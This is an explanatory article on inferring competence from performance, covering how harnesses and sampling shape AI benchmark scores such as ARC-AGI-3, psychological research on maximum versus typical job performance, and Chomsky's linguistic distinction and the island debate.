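# Competence and performance in claims about what AI models can do

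## What it means to say that a model can do something

Claims about what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do rest mostly on tests. A test result records performance, which is what a system does on a particular occasion under particular conditions. Someone who says that a model can add or write software also credits it with competence, meaning knowledge or an internal capacity that explains its results and that it would bring to other occasions. Linguists and psychologists have argued for decades over how to infer competence from performance in people. The argument has since extended to AI models, where it matters more now that developers and governments tie safety rules to what those models can do.

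In November 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-6.2 Astra became the first to score 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The test consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. But Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that the model scored only 70.3% when ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation behind the test, ran it on a standard setup instead of one adapted to OpenAI's models.

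The setups differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both, in an account of the model's predecessor. On the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward the notes that it chooses to write down. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses the record of a game when it grows long. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor, showed an even wider gap than GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize ran it at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that governs how much a model reasons before it acts:

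| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model, with effort set to none, scored 34 points higher on the adapted setup than its best score on the standard one. The headline is half right. A harness (another word for such a setup) helped produce the 99.9% in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, but a harness also helped produce the 62.7%, and every other score in the table likewise depends on both the model and a harness. The standard scores are also oddly uneven, with low effort doing worse than none. ARC Prize takes each score from a single run, so chance may account for some of that unevenness.

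ARC Prize reports two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra because they answer different questions. The standard setup compares models on equal terms, and by Faisal's account Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads there with 81.2%. The adapted setup measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on the adapted setup is the better evidence of whether it can work out unfamiliar games, because that setup supplied no rules, goals or moves. It only let the model go on using its own earlier thinking. ARC Prize fairly replies that the standard setup provides all the information a player needs, and that a future system with general intelligence should manage on those terms. Perhaps it should, but GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on the standard setup then measures both working out the games and keeping good notes, and the score alone doesn't show which went wrong.

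### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on text that its software has split into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and numbers. Training on a very large body of text fixes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it computes. Given some text, the model uses the weights to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For example, after the text "47 + 38 =", a small, weak model might give a probability of 0.6 to 75 (what a person gets by forgetting to carry the one), 0.3 to 85 (the right answer) and 0.1 to 95. All probabilities for this sum are invented for illustration, and the leading models of 2026 have no trouble with such sums.

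Probabilities are not yet an answer. A sampling method has to pick a token, after which the software adds it to the text and the model computes new probabilities for the token that follows. One common method always takes the likeliest token, and with it the weak model answers 75 every time. Another draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, which makes the model right on 30% of its attempts. Many systems also have a temperature setting, *T*, which replaces each probability *p*ᵢ with

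*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

A low temperature therefore favours tokens that were already likely. At *T* = 0.5, the chance of 85 falls to 0.09 / (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or about 20%. At *T* = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, the chance that 85 appears at least once in ten answers is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The success rate can therefore range from zero to about 97% with the same weights and the same question.

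The prompt, meaning the text the model receives, also matters, because each probability depends on all the text before it. Two correctly worked sums before the question might raise the probability of 85 to 0.7. A page of a careless pupil's homework might lower it, because the most likely continuation of such a page is another mistake.

A prompt can also lead the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. Here the model might write that 7 and 8 make 15, that it must carry the one, and that 4, 3 and 1 make 8. Each step is easier than the whole sum, and the model can use the steps it has already written to compute the next. If it gets each of the three steps right with probability 0.95, it reaches 85 about 86% of the time. Developers now train many models to reason this way even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

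More reasoning does not always help, though. With its long "thinking" mode on, the small open model Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 7.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On 93% of the problems, it repeated itself until it hit a limit of 32,768 tokens. With the mode off and the limit unchanged, the same weights scored between 44% and 52%, according to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026).

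Fine-tuning does change the weights. A developer takes a finished model and trains it further on a smaller set of examples; a few thousand correct sums might bring the probability of 85 close to 1. It is then hard to know whether the extra training taught the model to add or only got it to use something it had already learned. The Qwen model is an unusually clear case of the same puzzle, although its weights were edited directly. Researchers had GPT-6 Astra alter 0.016% of them, and the score in thinking mode rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Most of the ability that the edit appeared to add was already there. The experimenters traced the low score to reasoning loops, and *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) quotes a warning about such loops from Qwen's own documentation. Two of Novaknown's figures support that diagnosis. With thinking off, the edited model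 did no better than the unedited one, and on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the mathematics score only from 6.8% to 7.7% at most.

Finally, a model's results depend on the software around it, called the scaffold or harness. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, a program that constructs prompts, processes answers, tracks the state of a task and calls outside tools. If the tools include a calculator, the weak model only needs to copy out "47 + 38" in the right format to get 85 every time. The model and the calculator together can certainly add, but it is as doubtful as before whether the model can add on its own. In one trial, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own code during the games, and ARC Prize similarly treated the results as the combined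 performance of the model and its tools. A test's background conditions are everything in it besides the model and the question, including the prompt, the sampling method and the scaffold.

### Inability from failure, ability from success

Readers who ignore the conditions behind a score can wrongly infer inability from failure. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of mid-2026, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, although it had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the poor result to the official setup at the time. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh at each move. It also dropped the oldest entries from the record of the game once that record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's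 researchers kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. GPT-5.6 Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had previously got past the first.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in this finding. But The Decoder reported that François Chollet, the researcher who devised the test, accepted general-purpose settings as fair if their makers had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could use them. He did see a possible problem of parity between companies, and wanted the settings and the cost clearly stated. His concession implies that the earlier score was weak evidence of inability. A failure is evidence that a system lacks an ability only to the extent that a system with the ability would have succeeded under the same conditions, and a capable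 player that has to forget its reasoning after every move might well fail. Similarly, the weak model that always picks the most likely token will answer 75 every time, but may still get the sum right when it writes out the steps.

A correct answer does not by itself show that a model has an ability. A model that correctly answers 47 + 38 may have memorized the sum from its training text, in which case it may well fail on 48 + 39. Success is good evidence of an ability only if a system without that ability would probably have failed. Testers therefore change the numbers or keep their questions secret. ARC Prize scores leading models on unpublished games and requires the companies not to retain the data, though it acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time.

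Even when a test is kept secret, people can read too much into an honest success. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the claims of AI companies, called GPT-6 Astra's result impressive, but the key question in his *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) was how robust the capability is, and nobody yet knew. ARC Prize was also cautious, and declined to treat a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence, because its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. The later model gives some reason for that caution. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty telling what its user wants. This is one writer's judgement, based partly on other users' reports, but someone who knew only the 100% score would not have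 predicted it.

### Two older distinctions and the safety thresholds

Linguists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence (what a speaker knows of a language) from performance (what the speaker says or understands on a particular occasion). A speaker who is tired or whose memory is overloaded can make mistakes despite knowing the language, so a linguist who hears a slip does not immediately conclude that the speaker lacks the rule. Psychological testers distinguish maximum performance (how well someone does on a short test when they know they are being tested and are trying hard) from typical performance (how the same person does day to day). Testers can observe both under the right conditions, but linguists have to infer competence.

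This matters in practice for AI models because of capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes assessments of biological threats, cyber threats and threats from AI that improves itself (reviewed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Suppose a developer tested for one of these dangers, set the threshold at 80%, and got the two scores that GPT-6.2 Astra got on ARC-AGI-3. With the standard setup, the model would fall below the threshold and the developer could release it without the extra safeguards, but with the adapted setup it would score well above the threshold.

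People who later use the model do not have to use the tester's setup. They can sample ten answers where the tester sampled one, add tools, or find ways of working that, in Mowshowitz's phrase, "extract the intelligence". A developer who wrongly inferred inability from failure may learn of the mistake from these users. Wrongly inferring ability from success can also cause problems, because safeguards against a danger the model does not pose can get in the way of legitimate work, for instance in biology. To set the safeguards correctly, the developer would have to know about the model's latent competence, which is competence it has but has not yet shown in any test.

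## Maximum and typical performance in psychological testing, 1949 to 2012

The distinction between maximum and typical performance comes from the American psychologist Lee Cronbach. A test of maximum performance, such as an arithmetic test, is meant to show the best a person can do, so the tester encourages everyone to earn the highest score they can. A test of typical performance, such as a personality or interest questionnaire, is meant to show what someone is usually like or usually prefers, so trying hard isn't relevant.

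The division between tests of maximum and typical performance probably goes back to the first edition of Cronbach's *Essentials of psychological testing* (1949). Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, credit it to that edition and to the second, of 1960. But they quote the second edition, where Cronbach writes that tests of typical performance investigate "not what the person can do but what he does". Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, cite only the 1960 edition, so 1960 is the safer date.

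Cronbach's example was an employee's courtesy. Most people can be polite when they have to be, but an employer wants to know whether a new employee stays polite in her daily work. Courtesy, like almost anything else people do at work, has both a maximum and a typical level. Cronbach used the distinction to classify tests, and nearly three decades passed before anyone applied it systematically to job performance.

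### The supermarket cashiers

In 1988, Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli argued that people show maximum performance when they know that someone is evaluating them, have accepted an instruction to do their best, and are working for a period short enough to keep up the effort. People show typical performance when they are relatively unaware of any evaluation, nobody has told them to do their best, and the measure averages their work over a long time. The three researchers treated these as the ends of a continuum, so measures differ only in how close they are to either end.

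They then compared maximum and typical performance in cashiers from 12 supermarket chains, measuring how fast and how accurately each cashier processed items. *Predicting Top Performance* (Xu, 2010), a thesis on sushi chefs that reviews this research, describes two samples of 635 and 735 people, one of new hires and the other of established staff. For maximum performance, the researchers used a job sample test, in which cashiers did part of their job knowing it was a test. For typical performance, they used four weeks of the same cashiers' daily work, when the cashiers were not aware of any monitoring.

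The correlation between speed on the test and speed in daily work was 0.14 in one sample and 0.32 in the other. For accuracy, it was 0.11 and 0.17, on a scale where 0 means that the test was no guide to daily work and 1 means that it put the cashiers in exactly the same order, with the gaps between them in proportion. Xu lists the new hires first, so the lower figures are presumably theirs, perhaps because they were still learning the job during the four weeks. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences on one measure that goes with differences on the other, so speed on the test accounted for about 2% of the differences in daily speed in one sample and 10% in the other. Random measurement errors can also lower correlations, but Xu reports that these measures were highly reliable.

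A supermarket that hired the fastest cashiers on the test would therefore have ended up with many who were only average from day to day. Cascio and Aguinis (2001) argue in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* that this problem is general, because applicants take hiring tests under conditions that favour maximum performance but employers later judge them on typical performance. This mismatch may be one reason hiring procedures rarely account for more than a quarter of the differences in job performance.

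But it is doubtful that employers judge typical performance. Supervisors' ratings of the cashiers correlated more strongly with the test than with the four weeks of daily work. Klehe and Anderson suggest this is because people work harder when the boss comes to look. A supervisor who drops in to see how someone usually works may therefore see something closer to their maximum performance.

### Ability and motivation

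Sackett and his colleagues based their explanation on an old idea in the psychology of work, that performance depends on both ability and motivation. Ability covers knowledge of the relevant facts and skill in using them. Motivation consists of three choices: whether to work on the task at all (direction), how hard to work (level) and how long to keep it up (persistence). Campbell and Wiernik (2015), in *The Modeling and Assessment of Work Performance*, argue that knowledge, skill and these choices are the only direct causes of performance, and that everything else, including personality and pay, affects performance through them.

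Each condition for maximum performance deals with one of the choices. A cashier who knows that someone is watching can hardly avoid working on the task. If she has accepted an instruction to do her best, she will work hard, and over a short period she needs little persistence. These conditions keep everyone's motivation high, so the remaining differences in performance should mostly be differences in ability.

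An invented example shows how two people's ranking can differ between maximum and typical performance. Suppose a cashier's speed is her speed at full effort multiplied by the fraction of full effort she makes. Anna can process 20 items a minute but usually works at 60% effort, so her typical speed is 12 items a minute. Ben can process only 16 but usually works at 90%, so his typical speed is 14.4. Anna would be faster in a test that brought both to full effort, but Ben would process items faster over a month of ordinary work.

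If this is right, measures of ability should predict maximum performance better than typical performance, and measures of motivation should do the reverse. The evidence on ability mostly fits. In a 1993 follow-up study of supermarket cashiers, DuBois, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli found that general mental ability predicted maximum speed slightly better than typical speed. *Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance* (Witt and Spitzmüller, 2007) found that mental ability was related to maximum but not to typical performance among 96 programmers and 181 cash vault employees. These results are indirect, however, and nobody had yet checked whether people's effort rises when they know that someone is evaluating them.

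### Searching for prices, watched and unwatched

Klehe and Anderson tested this in a laboratory. They asked 150 students to imagine that they worked for a computer hardware shop and to find the prices of 103 products on two competitors' websites. The researchers chose a task that was easy to learn but dull and tiring. They blocked the sites' quick-search function, so participants had to click through the catalogues and tell apart products whose names differed by a single character. Eight people gave up because they found the work too strenuous or too boring, and the researchers lost the data of four more to technical problems, which left 138 participants.

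After ten minutes of practice and some questionnaires, the participants worked for an hour and a half, mostly alone. The computer had games and an open internet connection, and nothing stopped anyone from using them, but it recorded every action. About 45 minutes in, the experimenter came back and openly watched for five minutes. If a participant asked why, the experimenter answered only that this was a check on how they were doing. The averages changed as follows:

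| | Unwatched, before | Watched | Unwatched, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.5 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Efficiency of search strategy (score) | 1.29 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

Participants put in more effort while the experimenter watched, and their rate of correct prices was a quarter to a third higher. Their effort declined over time in both unwatched periods but held steady in the watched one. The correlations changed roughly as Sackett and his colleagues had expected. Time spent on the task correlated with the rate of correct prices at 0.59 and 0.55 in the unwatched periods, but at only 0.41 in the watched one. Scores on a test of relevant knowledge correlated with that rate at 0.33 and 0.25 in the unwatched periods and at 0.50 in the watched one.

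The participants' ranking also changed when the experimenter came in. Rates of correct prices in the two unwatched periods correlated at 0.73, but the watched period correlated at 0.65 with the period before it and at only 0.49 with the period after. All three correlations are well above those for the cashiers, probably in part because the students did one task in one sitting, while the cashiers' daily work stretched over four weeks. Klehe and Anderson concede that ninety minutes is short for observing typical performance, although some participants walked out even within that time.

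Two of the results fit the theory less well. First, motivation still mattered while the experimenter watched. Time on task remained one of the three best predictors of how well participants did, alongside knowledge and efficient searching, so the experimenter's presence had raised effort without making it equal across participants. Second, participants worked harder under observation but searched less cleverly than they did afterwards, when they were alone again (last row of the table). Klehe and Anderson suggest that the observer distracted them or made them anxious.

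The scores also varied more under observation, with a standard deviation of 0.51 correct prices per minute, against 0.33 and 0.37 without it. This is a further difficulty for the theory, because a test that makes everyone equally motivated removes one source of difference and might be expected to narrow the spread. The wider spread is compatible with the theory if effort multiplies ability, as in the example of Anna and Ben. Two people who could find 20 and 10 prices at full effort would find 10 and 5 at half effort, so the gap between them grows from 5 to 10 as effort rises. The wider spread is harder to explain if effort and ability add up. Klehe and Latham point instead to anxiety, which affects some people much more than others.

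They did their own study outside the laboratory, with 167 business students at a Canadian university. Classmates rated the students on 13 behaviours that make someone a good teammate. To measure maximum performance, classmates rated each student on a five-day project. The instructor had told the students about the ratings, which counted towards their grade, and urged them to do their best. To measure typical performance, other classmates rated the same behaviours after four months in an ordinary study group, where nobody had expected an evaluation. On a scale from 0 to 4, the students averaged 3.37 on the project and 3.20 in the study groups, and the two ratings correlated at 0.34.

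The theory did better here. Measures of ability predicted both ratings, but measures of motivation (answers to interview questions about past and future choices) predicted only the rating of typical performance. The contrast between the conditions was weak, though. When Klehe and Latham asked the students how much they had felt evaluated, tried their best and stayed focused, the answers averaged 3.16 out of 4 for the project and 2.90 for the study group. First-term business students apparently behave much of the time as if they were being graded. Only 79 of the students took part in the interviews that measured motivation.

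### What a correlation of 0.42 means

By 2012 enough studies existed to combine. Beus and Whitman (2012), in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, did so in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, and estimated the correlation between the two kinds of performance at 0.42. This is a corrected figure, meaning an estimate of what the correlation would be if the measures contained no random error. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, each of which runs from 0 (all error) to 1 (no error). In the price-search experiment, the watched period had a reliability of 0.69 and the unwatched period after it 0.67. The correction would therefore raise their correlation from 0.49 to

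0.49 / √(0.69 × 0.67) ≈ 0.72

which is far above the average that Beus and Whitman found.

A correlation is easier to grasp as a rate of agreement. If both scores follow the normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) and have a correlation of ρ, the chance that someone in the top half on one measure is also in the top half on the other is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

with the angle in radians. For ρ = 0.42 this comes to about 64%. With no relation at all it would be 50%, and with perfect agreement 100%. An employer who took the better half of the applicants on a test of maximum performance would thus get 64 people in every hundred who belonged in the better half from day to day, where drawing lots would have given 50. For the cashiers' speed, the uncorrected correlations of 0.14 and 0.32 work out at about 54% and 60%.

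Someone who does better than 84% of people on the test is one standard deviation above the average. With a correlation of 0.42, the best guess for that person's typical performance is 0.42 standard deviations above the average, or better than about 66% of people. There is still about a one in three chance that their typical performance is below average.

These figures measure how similarly people rank on the test and at work, not the size of the gap between their best and their usual work. If every cashier worked exactly 30% faster on the test than in the shop, the correlation would be 1, even though all of them worked below their best in the shop. Either finding, the higher averages under test conditions or the imperfect correlation, could occur without the other.

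Beus and Whitman also convert the correlation of 0.42 into a standardised difference of 0.93, which is large by the usual conventions, and take this to confirm that the distinction is strong. But the 0.93 reflects how closely the two measures go together, so a higher correlation, and hence a weaker distinction, would have produced an even larger number. The better argument for the distinction is that 0.42 is far below 1.

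The figure is also an average over quite different situations. Beus and Whitman found that it varied with the complexity of the task, the type of performance measure and the setting of the study. Three timing factors made no meaningful difference, which is somewhat at odds with the theory, since it includes a short period among its conditions. They confirmed the earlier finding that ability was more strongly related to maximum than to typical performance, and found the same for openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity and a liking for new ideas.

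Sackett himself thought the evidence was thin. In a 2007 review, quoted by Klehe and Latham, he called the work on this distinction his "biggest disappointment" because so few people had followed it up. He argued that a fair comparison would measure both kinds of performance reliably, at the same time, in the same way and with the same specificity. Field studies generally don't meet this standard, and laboratory studies are too brief to capture long-term performance. Some of the gap between 0.42 and 1 may therefore exist because studies compared different things. Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2017) found in *Performance = f(Ability × Motivation)?* that ability mattered relatively more than motivation for work-related tasks in the laboratory, but that the two were about equally important on the job, which is another reason to be careful with laboratory results.

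### Why a maximum performance is not a ceiling

Sackett and his colleagues defined maximum performance by the conditions under which it occurs. Cascio and Aguinis describe it as the peak level an employee can achieve. That is a natural way to read the term, but these studies did not measure whether people could have done better.

People told to do their best may not try as hard as they could, and a tester cannot see whether they have accepted the instruction. *Understanding and Assessing Cultural Intelligence*, a paper on tests of how well people handle cultural differences, acknowledges that participants knew they should make their best effort but that there was no guarantee they did. In Klehe and Anderson's experiment, participants spent 18% of the watched period off task, counting any pause of more than 30 seconds.

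Maximum conditions can also make people do worse. Klehe, Anderson and Hoefnagels found in 2007 that people with little confidence in their ability at an explaining task scored lower under maximum conditions than under typical ones. Klehe and her colleagues concluded that testing under maximum conditions underestimates the ability of people who doubt themselves. The less efficient searching of the watched students is consistent with this.

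Even a test that brought out everyone's full effort would control only their motivation. Their results would still depend on the tools, instructions and amount of practice the tester chose. With the same ability and effort, the students would surely have found more prices if the experimenters had left the quick-search function on. Researchers also disagree on how to identify a maximum. DuBois and her colleagues suggested using the level people reach when job demands are highest, as accountants might in tax season, while others have used the best result from ordinary work. These methods could give different maximums for the same person.

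A cashier who scans only 12 items a minute in a test may be slow, but she may also be nervous, new to the till or not trying. Researchers have since applied the distinction between maximum and typical performance to language models, which may also fail a test for reasons other than a lack of ability.

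## Competence and performance in linguistics and child psychology, from 1965

Listeners fail to understand certain sentences of their own language however hard they try, but linguists don't conclude that these listeners are ignorant of the language. Noam Chomsky distinguished competence (knowing a language) from performance (using it) partly to deal with such failures.

Chomsky wrote in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) that linguistic theory is mainly about an "ideal speaker-listener". This imaginary person knows the language perfectly, lives in a community where everyone speaks alike, and never suffers from limited memory, distraction, wandering attention or slips of the tongue. Performance would directly reflect competence only in such a person. Real speech is full of false starts, broken rules and changes of plan, and both the linguist and the child learning the language have to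 work out from it which rules the speaker has mastered.

Chomsky called a description of this knowledge a generative grammar. It is a system of rules explicit enough to give every sentence of the language a structure without relying on the reader's intelligence. It uses rules rather than a list of sentences because speakers can understand indefinitely many sentences they have never met. Most speakers can't state the rules, and Chomsky warned that what they say about their own knowledge may be wrong. A grammar specifies the structure of a sentence but not the steps by which a listener finds it, so it is not a model of how people talk or listen.

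### Sentences inside sentences

English speakers can put one clause in the middle of another. "The boy left" can become "The boy the girl brought left", and repeating the step gives "The boy the girl the host knew brought left". Most people understand the second sentence but lose track of the meaning in the third, which linguists call centre-embedded. It means that the boy left, the girl had brought him and the host knew the girl. To understand it, a listener has to remember three nouns before hearing a verb, then match the verbs to the nouns in reverse order.

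Chomsky therefore distinguished acceptability from grammaticality. A sentence is acceptable if people find it natural and understand it immediately. It is grammatical if the rules of the language give it a structure. The sentence about the boy and the host is grammatical but hardly acceptable. Grammaticality belongs to the study of competence. It is only one of the factors that affect acceptability, which belongs to the study of performance.

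Chomsky argued that it would not work to instead add a grammar rule forbidding more than one embedded clause. The difficulty can also arise when a sentence uses several different rules once each, so a limit on how often a rule may apply would miss many of the cases. Length alone doesn't cause the difficulty either. "This is the dog that chased the cat that caught the rat" also has a clause within a clause, but each new clause comes at the end, so the listener can finish with "the dog" before hearing "the cat". Earlier mathematical work had shown that a device with a fixed amount of memory can handle any number of clauses added at the end or the beginning, but only a limited number in the middle. The limits of human memory thus explain a pattern that an extra rule could at best describe.

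Chomsky also thought, though he wasn't certain, that a clause inside another clause of the same type was harder to understand than other kinds of nesting. Listeners' limited memory doesn't explain this difference. He suggested that they have a separate procedure for analysing each type of phrase, and find it difficult to start a procedure while they are still running it. The suggestion shows that he expected a theory of performance to predict which sentences will cause trouble and explain why.

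### A counting example

Suppose that a very simple language consists of strings in which some number of *a*'s comes before the same number of *b*'s. Two rules generate all of them:

S → *ab*

S → *a*S*b*

The first rule makes *ab* a string of the language. The second makes a new string by putting an *a* before any existing one and a *b* after it. Using the second rule twice and then the first gives *a*S*b*, *aa*S*bb* and *aaabbb*. In general, *n* − 1 uses of the second rule and one use of the first give *n* *a*'s followed by *n* *b*'s. The three nouns and three verbs in the sentence about the boy have the same pattern, although a listener also has to pair each noun with the right verb.

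One device recognises these strings by counting. It adds one for each *a*, subtracts one for each *b*, and accepts the string if the count ends at zero and no *a* came after a *b*. For *aaabbb*, the count runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. But the counter can only hold numbers up to 3, so the device fails at the fourth *a* of *aaaabbbb*. Another device has no rules. It looks up each string in a table with the entries *ab*, *aabb* and *aaabbb*, and rejects anything that isn't there. The two devices give the same answer to every string, so no test of their present behaviour could tell them apart.

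Now suppose that an engineer gives both of them more memory, so that the counter can reach 10 and the table has room for ten entries:

| Length of string | Counter up to 3 | Table with 3 entries | Counter up to 10 | Same table, room for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = 1 to 3 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| *n* = 4 to 10 | Fails | Fails | Accepts | Fails |
| *n* = 11 or more | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

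The counting device improves immediately, while the table just has seven empty rows. The engineer could fill them in, but would then be supplying the answers.

In *Finitary Models of Language Users* (1963), George Miller and Chomsky made this argument about arithmetic as well as grammar. They compared a device that stores the rules of arithmetic but has little working space with one designed to do only the sums that the first can manage. The two behave identically, but only the first would do better if given memory aids without further instruction. They thought that only the first kind of device could be a serious model of a person, because people improve in this way. For example, someone who can't multiply 347 by 286 in their head can usually do it on paper without another lesson.

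A claim about competence is therefore a claim about what would happen if a certain limit were lifted, and it is only as clear as the account of which limits count. If giving the lookup table a correct fourth row counted as lifting a limit, the table would be competent to accept *aaaabbbb*, but by the same reasoning every system would be competent at every task. The counting device should be credited with competence because its extra memory contains no information about *a*'s and *b*'s.

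Rules and memory are easy to tell apart in an invented device but not in a brain, so a linguist who blames a failure on a limit outside the grammar needs a theory of that limit, and preferably independent evidence for it. Such evidence exists for centre-embedding, since people also lose track of telephone numbers and shopping lists, which have nothing to do with grammar.

Pencil and paper help many readers to untangle the sentence about the boy, which suggests that an English speaker is more like the counter than the table. This evidence is imperfect, because a reader with a pencil may be solving a puzzle with the help of grammar lessons from school. Miller and Chomsky, criticising models that choose each word based on a fixed number of preceding words, also argued that a speaker would need too large a table. In "The people who phoned last week about renting the flat above the shop are from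 Leeds", the choice of "are" over "is" depends on "people", twelve words earlier. Even if only four words could come next at each point, the table would have to store 4¹², or about 17 million, different runs of twelve words, whereas one rule about subjects and verbs covers them all. Every additional word of distance would multiply the number of runs by four.

The argument doesn't establish whether the limit on embedding belongs to competence or performance. András Kornai, a Hungarian linguist, has argued against the usual view that natural languages are too complex for a device with a fixed amount of memory. If he is right, the limit could be part of the language itself, and English speakers would resemble a counter whose rules stop at 3.

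### Objections from other linguists

Dell Hymes, an American linguist and anthropologist, objected that Chomsky's notion of competence leaves out much of what a speaker has to know. Someone who could produce every grammatical sentence of English but had no idea when to use each one would be a very strange speaker. Hymes proposed a broader notion, communicative competence, which includes knowing whether a sentence is formally possible, whether people can process it, whether it suits the occasion, and whether anyone actually says such things.

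Chomsky's defenders can reply that grammar and tact are different kinds of knowledge, and that it is reasonable to study them one at a time. That seems fair, as long as nobody then treats tact, such as knowing when to apologise, as mere interference like tiredness or a noisy room. Hymes's objection also shows that describing someone as "competent" is incomplete without saying what they are competent at.

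Usage-based linguists, such as Joan Bybee and Michael Tomasello, object to separating competence from performance at all, because they think grammar grows out of use. On Tomasello's account, young children begin with particular phrases they have heard and only gradually generalise from them. Common irregular forms such as "kept" survive for centuries while rarer ones become regular, which suggests that speakers' knowledge includes how often they have met a form. If so, an idealisation that leaves out use would leave out part of that knowledge. Linguists who study language change have a similar complaint, since habits of speech often become part of the grammar over time.

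One reply is that where knowledge comes from and what it consists of are separate questions. A device could learn the two counting rules by generalising from *ab*, *aabb* and *aaabbb*, and it would still accept *aaaabbbb* once it had more memory. But the usage-based view makes the contrast between rule and table less sharp. A speaker with many half-generalised phrases would be partly like a device with rules and partly like one with a table, and extra memory would help with only some sentences.

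Critics also complain that "performance" became a catch-all. John Lyons, a British linguist, thought it unfortunate that Chomsky used the word for everything outside a deliberately narrow idea of competence. If a grammar allows a sentence that speakers reject, its author can always say that the sentence is grammatical but hard to process, so no evidence can count against the grammar. Sociolinguists add that the category allows social bias, because a linguist who describes the speech of an educated elite as "the language" may treat everyone else's speech as faulty performance.

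The memory explanation for centre-embedding is falsifiable. It predicted that listeners would find clauses in the middle of a sentence harder than clauses at the end, and the opposite result would have counted against it. Other appeals to performance are equally defensible only if they make predictions of their own.

### The dispute over islands

The best-known test of this is a long argument about questions. In "What did Sawyer say everyone knew the president had eaten?", "what" belongs with "eaten", and there seems to be no limit on how far apart the two can be. Yet "What did Sawyer wonder who committed?" sounds wrong to most people, even after they learn that Sawyer was wondering who committed an atrocity. Linguists call the parts of a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of islands. Since the 1960s, most of them have attributed islands to constraints in the grammar, and therefore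 to competence.

Counterexamples appeared almost as soon as the constraints did. In 1973, Chomsky observed that "What crimes does the FBI know how to solve?" is fine, but that the same question with "whether" in place of "how" is not. He called the "know how to" examples unique. In *Cognitive Constraints and Island Effects* (2010), Hofmeister and Sag see this as part of a pattern in which grammarians declare awkward cases special without giving an independent reason. They propose, with centre-embedding as a precedent, that many sentences that violate islands are grammatical but sound bad because several sources of difficulty add up until the listener gives up. A critic could therefore accuse both sides of protecting a theory, the grammarians by making exceptions and Hofmeister and Sag by attributing the bad sentences to performance.

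Hofmeister and Sag point out that acceptability comes in many degrees, which a simple ban does not explain. "This is the paper that we really need to find someone who understands" gets steadily worse as "someone" is replaced with "a linguist", "the linguist" and then "John". They also timed people reading such sentences piece by piece at their own pace, since slow reading is a sign of difficulty. When they made the question phrase more informative, using "which of the songs" instead of "what", but left the island unchanged, people read the sentences about as quickly as comparable ones without islands. People also rated them as more acceptable than the versions with "what". A purely structural ban gives no reason to expect either result.

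Jon Sprouse, Matt Wagers and Colin Phillips tried to test the processing theory directly. They reasoned that if islands are due to limited memory, people with better memories should mind them less. In *A test of the relation between working memory capacity and syntactic island effects* (2012), more than 300 English speakers rated sentences with four types of island. The researchers used two rating methods and two memory tests. The memory tests were serial recall, in which people repeat a list in order, and the n-back task, in which they say whether the current item matches the one a fixed number of places earlier. The researchers found no relation between memory and island effects in any of their analyses, and concluded that the source of the effects was more likely to be grammatical.

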